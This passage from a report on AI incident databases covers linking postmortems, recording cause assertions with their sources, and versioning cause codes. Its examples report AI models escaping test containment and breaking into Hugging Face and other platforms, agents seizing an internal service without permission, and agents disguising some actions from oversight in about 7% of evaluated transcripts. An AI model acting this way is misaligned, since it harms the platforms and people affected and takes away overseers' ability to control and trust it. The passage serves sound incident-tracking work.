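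The May event shows how a postmortem can reveal something a database could easily have missed. OpenAI's July update mentioned a few accounts accessed during other evaluations but gave no dates or names, so an editor had little to record. The August report gives a date, a platform and a description. The AIID counts actual unauthorised access as harm, so a new record seems justified. Calling it a variant would be risky, because Atherton and McGregor advise using the related-incident link when the system in either event is unknown.

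The failure of OpenAI's internal service is harder to classify. The AIID does not normally record outages, and by default it excludes errors confined to testing. But agents had taken control of a real service without permission, which is more serious than ordinary downtime. An editor could reasonably decide either way and should explain the choice in a note.

Anthropic's July post on its own intrusions also covered several events, and the AI Incident Database lists them as separate incidents. When one postmortem supports several records, each link needs to specify which findings apply to that record. Otherwise, Anthropic's explanation of how it trained Mythos 5 could end up as evidence about Opus 4.7.

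Atherton and McGregor also allow a broader record for a whole campaign alongside one for an event within it, if the campaign is a bounded episode and the event is worth finding separately. They warn against creating a record for every target. The break-in at Modal's customer might qualify for a separate record if that customer later published its own account.

The OECD monitor has the opposite problem, with several entries for one event. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, both describe the same break-in. The second reports breaches of Hugging Face and "four other platforms", whereas OpenAI's update described access to individual accounts on four services. Someone who added up the entries would count the incident twice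 and might overstate the number of victims.

An editor has grounds to merge two entries if a postmortem clearly covers both. The AIID handles duplicates by retiring one identifier and redirecting it to the other, so old citations still lead to a record. Merging two records is much easier than separating them after people have edited the combined version, so a related-incident link is the safer first step in doubtful cases.

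A single record can merge too many events. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines events involving OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in one entry dated 23 August. A reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face. No single cause code could describe the entry well, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a restricted environment while Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody left open.

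The variant test relies on recorded causes, which a postmortem may change. Suppose the same agent deletes a second library's borrower accounts, and the press attributes both losses to a software fault. An editor would probably call the second event a variant of the first. If the developer then finds that an employee ordered the deletion at the second library, the causes are no longer similar and the events are only related. An editor who accepts a new cause for one record should therefore check any variants attached to it.

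### Why a postmortem is both a response and evidence

In December 2022, the AIID added a response feature, with a form that let organisations directly or indirectly involved in an incident submit their side of it. The AIID also planned to credit companies on its website for doing so. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, explained that the security industry had established ways for organisations to report their own incidents, whereas AI had none.

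The accompanying definition was narrower. The AI Incident Database (AIID) limited responses to official public statements by an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system, and expected them to cover causes, repairs and prevention. In practice, the AIID was more flexible. One of its examples is Facebook's account of removing a network of fake profiles with AI-generated faces. Facebook had not run the network, but the AIID accepted the account because the company was responsible for protecting its users.

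The October 2026 editors' guide broadens the term "response", which used to mean a statement by the organisation allegedly responsible for an incident. Atherton and McGregor define a response as "a concrete action taken because of an incident" to investigate, contain, correct or otherwise address it. Courts, regulators, insurers and harmed parties, among others, can take such action. A recall or a refund counts, but a general policy announcement counts only if it is tied to the incident or to a defined group of incidents. One document can report several responses.

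OpenAI's post of 21 July fits the new definition well. The company reported tightening controls on its infrastructure, notifying the maker of some vulnerable software and working with Hugging Face on the investigation. The post also contains evidence about the cause, including OpenAI's view that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The AI Incident Database labels both this post and Hugging Face's disclosure as "Response". The label alone does not show that OpenAI built the models and Hugging Face was their victim, or that either document is relevant to the cause.

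A researcher studying how often developers act after an incident needs to find the postmortem among the responses, while a coder reconsidering the cause needs to find it among the evidence. The simplest solution is to give one link both labels. A notice that the library's borrowers will receive free replacement cards would get only the response label, because it contains no information about why the accounts vanished.

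### What to store with the link

A web address and a publication date are not enough to explain why a document is attached to a record. These fields would cover most cases:

| Field | What to enter | Entry for OpenAI's July post |
|---|---|---|
| Document type | Disclosure, statement, postmortem, outside investigation or legal filing | Preliminary statement |
| Link type | Response, evidence about cause, or both | Both |
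| Author's role | Developer, deployer, harmed party, regulator or outsider | Developer and deployer; also a harmed party |
| Dates | Publication, revisions, retrieval and the period covered | Published 21 July; updated 28 and 29 July |
| Claims it bears on | The specific facts or findings it supports or disputes | Which models took part, their motive, other accounts affected |
| Archived copy | A saved file for each version | Three files |

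A postmortem's author can have several roles in an incident. The AIID's record lists OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer, and lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. If the field for the author's role allowed only one value, a coder might mistake OpenAI's post for a victim's statement and overlook the company's responsibility for the models.

The claims field matters most when a document covers only part of an event. METR's investigation looked at the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's investigation process and its plans for improvement were outside its scope. A coder therefore cannot treat METR's silence on those subjects as evidence that OpenAI handled the warnings well. The field can also record that one document relied on another. OpenAI used METR and Redwood's work in preparing its report, so where the two agree, they may not be offering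 independent evidence. (The cause itself needs fields of its own, which are a separate matter from the link.)

Archived copies are necessary because companies edit their postmortems. OpenAI dated its July updates and placed them above the original text. Edits can change facts that a coder might use, as Anthropic's did when it corrected its September assessment the day after publishing it.

The AIID already stores each postmortem's text and retrieval date. An editor could also store a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. A program could then check the page each week and alert an editor if the hash had changed. The program should ignore menus and advertisements, which change constantly. When the substance changes, the editor should save the new version and keep the old one, because an earlier coder may have relied on the old wording.

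### Reports that developers must file by law

Some incident reports go to a public authority instead of a website. Sidhu and colleagues propose that developers and others file them in stages. The first report would contain what the reporter can reasonably know at the time, and the authority would give it an ID. Follow-up and final reports would carry the same ID, and the reporting system would stamp each report with its submission time. Reporters would mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. They would describe what the AI system did separately from what they suspect caused it, and could select "unknown" as the cause.

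OpenAI's public statements roughly followed this pattern, with a preliminary account on 21 July, updates a week later and a full report on 26 August. A shared ID would have made it easy to connect these statements to each other, but not to Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face would have filed its own initial report five days before OpenAI did and received a different ID. The authority would have had to discover that both companies were reporting the same event, so staged reporting only solves the matching problem for a single reporter.

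Existing frameworks also differ in how soon they request detail about causes. The European Commission's draft form initially requests a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's common reporting framework, which is a benchmark and not a law, requests more detail from the outset. It distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. A database can easily import these categories, but the reporter chooses among them when the least is known about the incident. The database should therefore record which stage of report each imported code came from.

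The legal duties themselves are fairly narrow:

- *European Union*: Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise.
- *California*: SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
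- *New York*: The RAISE Act, as amended, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version had set much higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Not all of these duties apply yet. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. In the EU, Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for such systems. Under a separate EU duty, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. An editor should check the current timetable before drawing conclusions from a missing report.

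Even where a duty applies, it may not cover an incident that a public database would record. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known death or injury, so much of California's definition does not apply. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Whether that would meet the legal standard is debatable.

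The public will rarely see these reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information and does not provide for routinely publishing individual reports. Database editors will therefore usually learn of a filing only when a company mentions it or a court case reveals it. They can still record the authority, the stage and any reference number, and mark the document as unavailable. If the report becomes public years later, the reference number will identify the right record much more reliably than a company name and an approximate date.

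## Recording who assigned a cause and on what evidence

After an editor attaches the developer's postmortem to the library's record, the record contains two explanations of the same event. The cause code still reads "software malfunction", and a reader cannot tell from the code whether the coder relied on a journalist, a library spokesperson or the developer's logs.

A *cause assertion* is a cause code stored with its source, its coder, the date, the codebook version and the coder's confidence. One incident can have several assertions, even contradictory ones, because each has its own source and date.

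### What a bare label leaves out

In August 2023, at least ten of Cruise's driverless taxis lost their internet connection in San Francisco and blocked traffic. The model-written note in OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Cause Traffic Chaos in San Francisco After Connectivity Failure* (2023) refers to the taxis' "malfunction (loss of internet connectivity)". If a researcher copied only "malfunction" into a spreadsheet, a later reader might think the driving software had failed. The mobile network could equally have been at fault, or Cruise might have designed cars that worked badly without a connection. These possibilities call for different repairs. The spreadsheet would also not show that a language model had chosen the word.

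A cause label recorded without its source can also make the cause look better supported than it is. Incident 1627, the AIID's record of an intrusion by a Claude model, has sixteen reports. If ten of them repeated Anthropic's July diagnosis, all ten would rest on a single investigation. The coder should therefore record who originally made the causal claim, as well as the document in which it appeared.

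Unless each label comes with its codebook, nobody can tell whether two coders disagreed about the facts or about what the label means. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, use "misalignment" in different senses.

### Where the AIID keeps causes

The AIID's core record has no field for cause. The field for implicated systems comes closest, but Atherton and McGregor warn editors that listing a system there does not prove a technical defect. An editor could explain a cause in the optional note, but researchers couldn't easily count or compare causes written as free text.

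The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts classification schemes, which it calls taxonomies, alongside its records. Its *List of taxonomies* names three in use and makes their contributors responsible for them. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harms. Another, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These categories reveal little about mechanism, since a faulty duplicate finder and a badly trained model could both count as unintentional failures by an AI after deployment. The third, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), deals directly with technical causes.

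The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that a language-model pipeline from Arcola AI has classified every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) under the MIT taxonomies. This seems to conflict with Sidhu and colleagues' observation that no taxonomy covers the whole database, but the two statements may refer to different copies of the data or different dates. The AIID's *MIT* page describes its labels as "generated automatically". The only taxonomy currently claimed to cover every incident therefore has machine-assigned labels, which is a good reason to record whether the coder was a person or a program.

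### How GMF ties a label to evidence

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed GMF to make use of the little that outsiders know about why a system failed. An annotator begins with the facts that are easiest to establish and works towards the cause:

1. The annotator reads the attached reports and identifies the system's goal, such as translation. News articles usually make this clear.
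2. The annotator finds earlier AIID incidents with the same goal and checks which technologies other annotators assigned to them.
3. Using those examples, the reports and expert knowledge, the annotator chooses the technologies that the system probably used.
4. The annotator narrows the earlier incidents to those with similar technologies, looks at their failure labels, and chooses the likely failure causes.

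For each label, the annotator links at least one passage from the reports that justifies it. Free-text comments can explain the reasoning or point to other evidence. (Allmendinger and colleagues, who have also worked on coding rules, treat a label without a supporting quotation as void.)

The annotator also marks each label as "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known technical failure "almost certainly contributes" to the incident, while a potential one "probably" does. A failure that only possibly contributes should get neither mark. Both marks describe the annotator's confidence, so an annotator can mark a cause as known based on a news article alone.

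Pittaras and McGregor report that about 49% of labels in the first 41 incidents were known and 51% potential. Those figures combine goals, technologies and causes, so they don't show how often annotators felt sure of a cause. The live counts give some indication, since annotators have marked "generalization failure", where a system performs poorly on inputs unlike its training data, as known in 68 incidents and potential in 24. The first 41 incidents also averaged 3.78 failure causes each, which suggests that a database that allowed only one cause per incident would lose much of this information.

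Relying on earlier incidents can spread poorly supported labels. Suppose an annotator gives one offensive chatbot the label "distributional bias" on thin evidence. A second annotator finds that precedent and applies the same label to a similar chatbot, and a third then finds two precedents. The label now looks well established, although nobody has examined any training data. The linked passages may not reveal the problem, because a quotation can show that a chatbot insulted people without showing why. Annotators can limit this problem by stating in their comments when a label rests mainly on precedent.

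### Uncertainty and disagreement between coders

Better sources would resolve some of this uncertainty, but probably not all of it, even if the law required every developer to report. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents together with the CSET and GMF taxonomies. They distinguish information that is unavailable to a database from information that nobody can obtain. A developer's logs may have missed the relevant activity or been destroyed, and customers may have modified the system in ways that its developer never saw.

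Causal claims are also difficult because they depend on what would have happened without the AI system's behaviour, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic's resampling experiments tried to answer this kind of question, but they required the original transcripts and access to the model.

A codebook should let coders record a cause as "undetermined" and say why. If the library's developer is still investigating, an editor should check again later. If the developer has deleted the logs, the editor may have to leave the cause undetermined permanently.

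Coders can also disagree when they have the same evidence. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced variation between annotators using the CSET taxonomy but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figure for how often annotators agreed. Their finding concerns harms, but causes are unlikely to be much easier to code, since reporters can usually describe a harm more directly than the mechanism behind it.

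Another problem with GMF, as Paeth and colleagues point out, is that it covers technical failures, whereas the AIID also includes harm from systems that worked as designed. If an employee with a grudge had told the library's agent to delete everything, GMF might offer no suitable failure cause. An annotator who felt obliged to choose one would make misuse look like a technical fault. Incidents that last for months are also hard to code, because the developer may update the system partway through, and a cause that applied to the first version may not apply to the second.

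Storing each coder's labels separately lets researchers see where coders disagree. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a page for a label set called *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which suggests that it stores at least one annotator's labels separately. If records named the coder and the codebook version, a researcher could find incidents that two people had coded from the same documents under the same rules, and measure how often they agreed.

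### Whether a developer's statement makes a cause "known"

In GMF, as Paeth and colleagues describe it, editors and experts review labels over time and upgrade or downgrade them. A new postmortem is an obvious occasion for such a review, and an editor might be tempted to mark as "known" every "potential" cause that the developer confirms.

A postmortem usually mixes facts that the developer could check with interpretations of those facts. Anthropic's July post on its cybersecurity tests contained both. The company could check that the test environments had been open to the internet, and it had little reason to invent a fault for which it shared responsibility. A coder could reasonably have marked the open connection as a known contributing cause, and would have had no reason to change that after the September assessment.

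The July claim about what the models believed was an interpretation that made the models' behaviour look better. A coder who had marked it as known would have had to withdraw it in September. Atherton and McGregor make the related point that an institution, as a primary source, can be authoritative about what it did while remaining "self-protective about responsibility".

A sensible rule would let a developer's statement alone establish a specific fact if the developer could observe it directly and had no obvious motive to misreport it. Explanations of why a model acted as it did should normally stay "potential" until the developer publishes evidence that others can examine, or an outsider tests the explanation. This rule will sometimes be too cautious, because a developer may well be right about its model before anyone else can check. In such cases, the coder can note this in a comment.

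The record should also have separate fields for confidence and source. Even if a coder is nearly certain that a developer has correctly described its own server settings, readers should still be able to see that the information came from the developer.

### How software vulnerability records keep sources apart

People who track software flaws have dealt with competing labels for years. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record. An authorised organisation, often the software's maker, creates the record and normally labels the flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types such as storing a password as plain text.

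Weakness labels differ somewhat from incident causes because they describe flaws in a product, and outsiders can often examine the product. But the record still has to accommodate organisations that know different things and may disagree.

A CVE record has sections called containers. The CVE Program allows one container for the organisation that assigned the identifier and any number for other approved publishers. Only the assigning organisation is supposed to edit its container, but for a while the programme also added references there under a temporary exception. CVE Program (2024) describes the solution, a separate container for the programme's own additions.

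According to heise online's *CVEs*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds details such as a weakness label in its own container only when the assigning organisation has left them out. The containers therefore do not always hold two labels to compare.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has come closer to showing labels side by side. Its analysts add weakness labels to CVE records using only publicly available material, much like a coder working from press reports. In November 2019, the NVD began displaying the assigning organisation's weakness label next to its own, so users could see where a company and an outside analyst had classified the same flaw differently.

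That second label has probably become less common in 2026. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would prioritise vulnerabilities that met certain criteria and list the rest without immediate analysis. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear its backlog. Many new records may therefore have a label only from the organisation that created them, which is often the company responsible for the flaw.

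The current rules, in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August. Several of them would suit an incident database:

- *Several causes*: A record must give a type or cause for the vulnerability, and may give more than one.
- *Missing information*: An organisation may state that it cannot yet determine the type or cause, but must add one when it has enough information. The August version introduced this exception.
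- *Disputes*: An organisation that marks a record as disputed must explain why. Programme members that display the record must show both the mark and the explanation.
- *Changes to the rules*: New rules do not apply retroactively to records already published.

The CVE rules also treat admissions and refusals differently. If a supplier concludes that its product has a vulnerability, other organisations should normally agree. If the vulnerability is already public and the supplier declines to assign an identifier, or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. An incident database could accept a developer's admission that something went wrong more readily than its denial. However, the CVE rule covers whether a flaw exists and does not make the supplier the final authority on its cause.

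A dispute mark on a whole record can be too broad. If the library accepted that the agent had deleted its accounts but rejected the developer's explanation, the mark should apply only to the explanation. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a similar idea for a pilot project, in which disputes would be handled for individual containers. Organisations consulted about the pilot worried that new information in published records might confuse users. An incident database might also confuse users if it listed five assertions without showing how they differed.

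Both systems also preserve earlier values. NVD entries have long included a change history showing the date, old value and new value of each edit. The CVE Program distributes its records through a public repository, so users can recover earlier versions of a file. None of this guarantees good labels. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) reports that the key discussions at an October 2025 workshop for organisations that assign identifiers still included how to map vulnerabilities to their root causes.

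### The fields of a cause assertion

A database can describe where its information comes from using PROV, a general vocabulary published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. PROV has three basic terms. An *entity* is a thing such as a document or a piece of data, an *activity* is something that happens over time, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

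When an editor codes the library incident, the editor is the agent, the coding session is the activity, and the newspaper article is an entity that the activity uses. The session generates a new entity, the cause assertion. The codebook is a plan, PROV's term for the instructions an agent follows. If a language model does the coding, the model becomes the agent, and PROV can record that it acted on the editor's behalf.

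PROV describes how somebody produced a statement but not whether the statement is true. It also has no standard field for a coder's confidence or for whether a cause was the main one. A usable cause assertion therefore needs a few additions. The eight fields below are assembled from existing practice, and none of the databases discussed here appears to use the whole set:

| Field | What to enter | Existing practice it draws on |
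|---|---|---|
| Code | One label from the codebook, or "undetermined" with a reason | GMF failure labels; CVE rule on missing information |
| Role | Main or contributing cause | OECD reporting framework, which separates direct causes from contributing factors |
| Source | The saved document, and whoever made the claim in it | Separate CVE containers |
| Passage | The exact words that the coder relied on | GMF's linked passages |
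| Coder | A named person, or a model and its version | OECD's mark for AI-generated text |
| Codebook version | The edition of the definitions in force | Numbered versions of the CVE rules and the AIID guide |
| Confidence | Known or potential | GMF |
| Date | The day the coder made the assertion | NVD change history |

Each assertion contains one code, so an incident with three causes needs three assertions. This lets a coder record confidence in one cause and doubt about another. Each code should have a permanent identifier as well as a name, in case a later edition of the codebook renames it. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for such identifiers and for definitions clear enough to settle disputes, but it appears on a test version of the site and may not be in force.

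Suppose the library's accounts vanished on 2 March 2026. The developer's postmortem, published on 5 May, reports that the agent wrote out the instruction to keep active accounts and then deleted them anyway. Two assertions might look like this, with invented quotations:

| Field | After the newspaper story | After the postmortem |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Software malfunction | Misalignment |
| Role | Main | Main |
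| Source | Newspaper article, quoting the library's director | Developer's postmortem, first version |
| Passage | "The software went haywire overnight" | "It restated the limit, then removed the active accounts" |
| Coder | Editor A | Editor B |
| Codebook version | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Confidence | Potential | Potential |
| Date | 4 March 2026 | 7 May 2026 |

The passages show why the first assertion is weak. The director knew that the accounts had disappeared but had probably not seen the agent's logs, so "went haywire" is not much of a diagnosis. The second assertion has better evidence, but it remains "potential" because it depends on the developer's interpretation of the agent's written reasoning and no outsider has tested it.

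Both editors used version 1.2 of the codebook, so a change in definitions cannot explain the different codes, but a difference in the editors' judgement might. Editor A could check this by coding the postmortem independently, which would produce a third assertion. The library might supply a fourth if it disclosed that it had let the agent delete accounts without staff approval. A coder could enter that permission as a contributing cause, with the library as the source. The database's maintainers would still have to decide which main cause to display as current and how to replace one with another.

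### The cost to volunteer editors

Eight fields for every cause is a lot to ask of volunteers, and experience with GMF suggests that this is a serious objection. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that manual technical annotation takes a lot of effort. The AI Incident Database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* reports that the AIID's first taxonomy covered every incident in the database at its launch. By contrast, Paeth and colleagues counted GMF labels on only 188 of more than 750 incidents by 2024.

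An editor would need roughly 430 hours to find and copy the supporting passages for the 1,366 incidents on file in March 2026, assuming five minutes per passage and an average of 3.78 causes per incident, as in the first GMF batch. This excludes the time needed to read the reports and choose the codes.

The software can fill in the fields for coder, date and codebook version when an editor logs in, and the editor can select the source from the reports already attached to the record. Anyone who assigns a code responsibly has already read the evidence and judged its strength, so the extra work is mainly copying the passage and making two selections from short menus. If the passage is omitted, the next editor of Incident 1627, for example, might have to reread all sixteen reports to find out where a label came from.

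The database also doesn't need to record every incident in the same detail. NIST now reanalyses a changed record only when it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis, and users can request a review of other records. An incident database could similarly require all eight fields only when a postmortem appears, sources disagree or a researcher asks for a review. Other incidents could have a cause code with its source and the fields that the software fills in, or no cause code.

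Language models could reduce the work further by suggesting codes and supporting passages, a kind of automation that Pittaras and McGregor anticipated. Because the AIID stores the full text of each report, a simple program could confirm that a suggested passage appears there, but not that it supports the code. A person should check that before the database marks a machine-suggested cause as "known", and the coder field should name both the model and the person who checked its work.

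## Changing a cause code without losing its history

The library's record now has two cause assertions, "software malfunction" from March and "misalignment" from May, and somebody has to decide which one the database displays. Overwriting the old code would be easiest, but the figures of anyone who downloaded the data in April would no longer match the database, and they could not tell whether the editors had learned something or had only changed their definitions.

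### Four reasons for a change

A code can change for four quite different reasons:

- *New evidence*: The developer publishes its postmortem, and the logs point to another cause. The old code was a fair reading of what was public.
- *Coder's mistake*: The newspaper reported that an employee had ordered the deletion, but the coder missed that paragraph. The old code was wrong on the day the coder entered it.
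- *New codebook or classifier*: The database splits "software malfunction" into "tool failure" and "agent error", or switches to a different language model for coding. Nobody has learned anything about the library.
- *Redrawn boundary*: Editors find that one record combines two libraries' losses and split it, or that two records describe the same loss and merge them. The old code may have fitted only one of the events.

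Each change should therefore have a reason code, chosen from a list like this one. Suppose 200 incidents are coded as malfunction in January, and 40 of them no longer have that code in December. Editors changed ten because of postmortems, four because of coders' mistakes and twenty under a new codebook, and six disappeared in merges. Without reason codes, it would look as if one code in five had been wrong, when new evidence overturned only 5% of them. The four mistakes matter to whoever trains the coders, and the 26 changes from the new codebook and merges have no bearing on how reliable press coverage is.

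A cause code can change for two reasons at once. When Anthropic changed its diagnosis, for example, it had both new evidence and a broader definition. A coder can separate the two effects by first applying the old codebook to the new evidence and storing the result, then applying the new codebook to the same evidence.

Google DeepMind's definition requires a misaligned system to cause harm knowingly. If the old codebook had the same requirement, a cautious coder might enter "undetermined" for Mythos 5 on the September evidence. Under Anthropic's broader definition, the same evidence supports "misalignment". Comparing the intermediate code with the final one shows how much of the change came from the definition.

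### When a language model relabels everything

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports, can change an incident's labels without new evidence. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, says one reason for building the tool was to apply new or updated taxonomies to incidents that people had already classified under older ones.

On 23 June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) announced changes to how the tool processed reports and a rerun of every incident that the previous version had classified. The same update replaced a harm severity scale of 0 to 10 with one of 1 to 5. A score of 4 was below the middle of the old scale but is the second-highest on the new one, so a score is hard to interpret unless the scale's version is stored with it. An advantage of rerunning every incident is that all the labels come from one version of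 the tool, so a trend over time is less likely to result from mixing versions.

A second rerun is planned. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two human reviewers on ten incidents, and ran each model three times on those incidents to see how often it gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average across five taxonomies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. If the 94% figure held for all 1,600 incidents in the tracker, a rerun would change roughly 96 labels in each taxonomy even with the same reports, model and instructions. This is only a rough estimate because it is based on ten incidents, but many projects have no estimate. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* evaluates one model on a single run and leaves stability between runs to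 future work.

The instructions also affect how well models agree with reviewers. Four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers on the EU AI Act's risk levels less often than chance would predict. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now plans to reclassify the whole database using its updated choice of model and the revised instructions.

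Using human coders would not solve the problem. The two reviewers' agreement score on harm severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did best on the causal taxonomy, but its categories contain little information about mechanism, so good results there don't show that a model could reliably distinguish malfunction from misalignment.

Many old labels appear to have changed. An older page that is still online, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, classes 35% of incidents as high-risk under the EU AI Act and 3% as unacceptable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now gives 26% and 5%. New incidents could account for some of the difference, but other figures on the older page imply a total of about 1,217 incidents, about 426 of them high-risk. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives a current total of 1,600, and 26% of that is 416.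 If no label had changed, almost none of the nearly 400 added incidents could have been high-risk. More likely, the tool moved a fair number of older incidents out of that category.

The tracker only partly documents its reruns. It has announced them in dated notes, and according to Mylius, the tool stores a short justification for every classification. Since June 2025 the tool has also listed ambiguities and alternative interpretations. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current overview doesn't show a version number or a log of earlier labels. In April 2025 the tool used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so the model assigning the labels could change without anyone editing the tool.

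The reports can also change between reruns. AIID editors attached Anthropic's September assessment to the Mythos 5 record, so any rerun that covers that record will include more evidence. If the label then changed, the new document, model or instructions could be responsible. The tracker's maintainers could find out by running the old version on the new reports before switching. They would need to do this while the old model was still available, and to store the model, instructions and list of reports with each label.

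Some changes in a rerun will be chance variation, and others will correct real errors. Mylius's spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give. Unless a person checks a change against the reports, its reason code should be "new classifier" and not "coder's mistake", even if the new label looks better.

### Two dates for every code

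The library's accounts vanished on 2 March 2026, and the database listed the cause as malfunction from 4 March until May. The table needs to store both the *event date*, when the incident happened, and the *recorded date*, when a particular code was entered in the database. Database designers call a table with both kinds of date *bitemporal*.

The table should also be append-only, which means that editors can add rows but cannot alter or delete them. Each row below records a decision about which cause assertion to treat as current:

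| Row | Event date | Current code | Recorded | Replaces | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Software malfunction | 4 March | None | First code |
| 2 | 2 March | Misalignment | 12 May | Row 1 | New evidence |
| 3 | 28 February | Misalignment | 3 June | Row 2 | New evidence |

Editor B wrote the misalignment assertion on 7 May, and the database adopted it five days later, after another editor had checked it. In June the developer amended its postmortem. Its logs showed that the deletion had begun on Saturday 28 February, while the library was closed, and staff had noticed only on Monday. The amendment moved the incident from March to February but didn't change its cause.

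To find what the database held on a given day, known as the as-of date, a program takes three steps:

1. It ignores every row recorded after that day.
2. It ignores any row that one of the remaining rows replaces.
3. It filters what is left by event date and code.

A search for March malfunctions as of 1 April includes the library incident. As of 15 May, it is still a March incident, but its cause code is misalignment. As of 30 June, it is no longer a March incident. Someone checking a report written in April can set the as-of date to April and get the figures its author would have seen.

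If two rows are both valid and neither replaces the other, the query returns both, so the same table can hold codes that coexist. Incident merges and splits need their own rows. Otherwise, a query about June might apply a merge that editors made in July, and the number of incidents would be wrong even if every code was right. The software should set the recorded date itself so nobody can backdate a decision.

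An append-only table can conflict with privacy, because an editor may have to remove a private person's name from a quoted passage. The table can allow an authorised editor to blank the passage while keeping the code, the dates and a note of the removal. This small exception to the rule against alterations leaves the code's history intact.

### What the AI Incident Database preserves

The AIID sets a stricter standard for rewriting an incident's description than for adding a report. In the guide's second version, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add a report when it contributes material facts, a primary document or a substantially different perspective. Editors should rewrite the description only when new information changes "the essential event, harm, or AI mechanism", so that the description doesn't become a running news digest.

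If later reporting undermines a core premise, such as the claim that a video was AI-generated, editors should pause the entry or revise it to show the uncertainty. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, they may need to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. This rule mainly concerns whether an AI incident took place, so it gives less guidance when everyone agrees on the event but the developer changes its explanation.

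Atherton and McGregor warn editors about hindsight bias, and advise them to preserve the chronology and distinguish what was known at each stage. The editor's note is the obvious place to do this, and the guide has a template for a dated line about a later investigation or correction. But the guide says such notes are "always optional" and tells editors to use them sparingly. By contrast, it tells editors not to change an incident's boundary silently, and asks for a recoverable change record when they clean up old entries in bulk.

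The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), the record of the Mythos 5 intrusion, shows the effect of leaving notes optional. Editors attached Anthropic's September assessment as a response, in an abridged form that could be used for all four incidents. The record's description covers the malicious package, the 15 systems that ran it and the credentials it collected. Both of Anthropic's accounts include these facts, so editors had no pressing reason to rewrite the description.

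The editor's note explains how the editors chose the date and lists the three incidents disclosed on 30 July, but it doesn't mention that Anthropic later changed its diagnosis. Readers can learn this only from the last of sixteen reports. A researcher searching the notes for revised causes would miss this record, and couldn't tell whether other records without such a note had a stable explanation or a revision that the editors hadn't noted.

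The page has a "View History" link, but it displays no cause code for Incident 1628, so it can't show what happens in the history when editors replace a code. Atherton and McGregor do not set a rule for logging changes to labels from the separate taxonomies. An editor or researcher should therefore check the history of a classified incident before relying on that view for old codes.

Paeth and colleagues explain that the database can also be downloaded as a snapshot of a particular day, which preserves the labels it includes. By comparing snapshots from June and September, a researcher can see that a label changed, but not who changed it or why. If the label changed in July and again in August, neither snapshot contains the value in between. Snapshots are still worth keeping as a backup. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers who study entities to record the date of their export, since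 merging two entities can change the counts without any new incident.

### How transport investigators revise their findings

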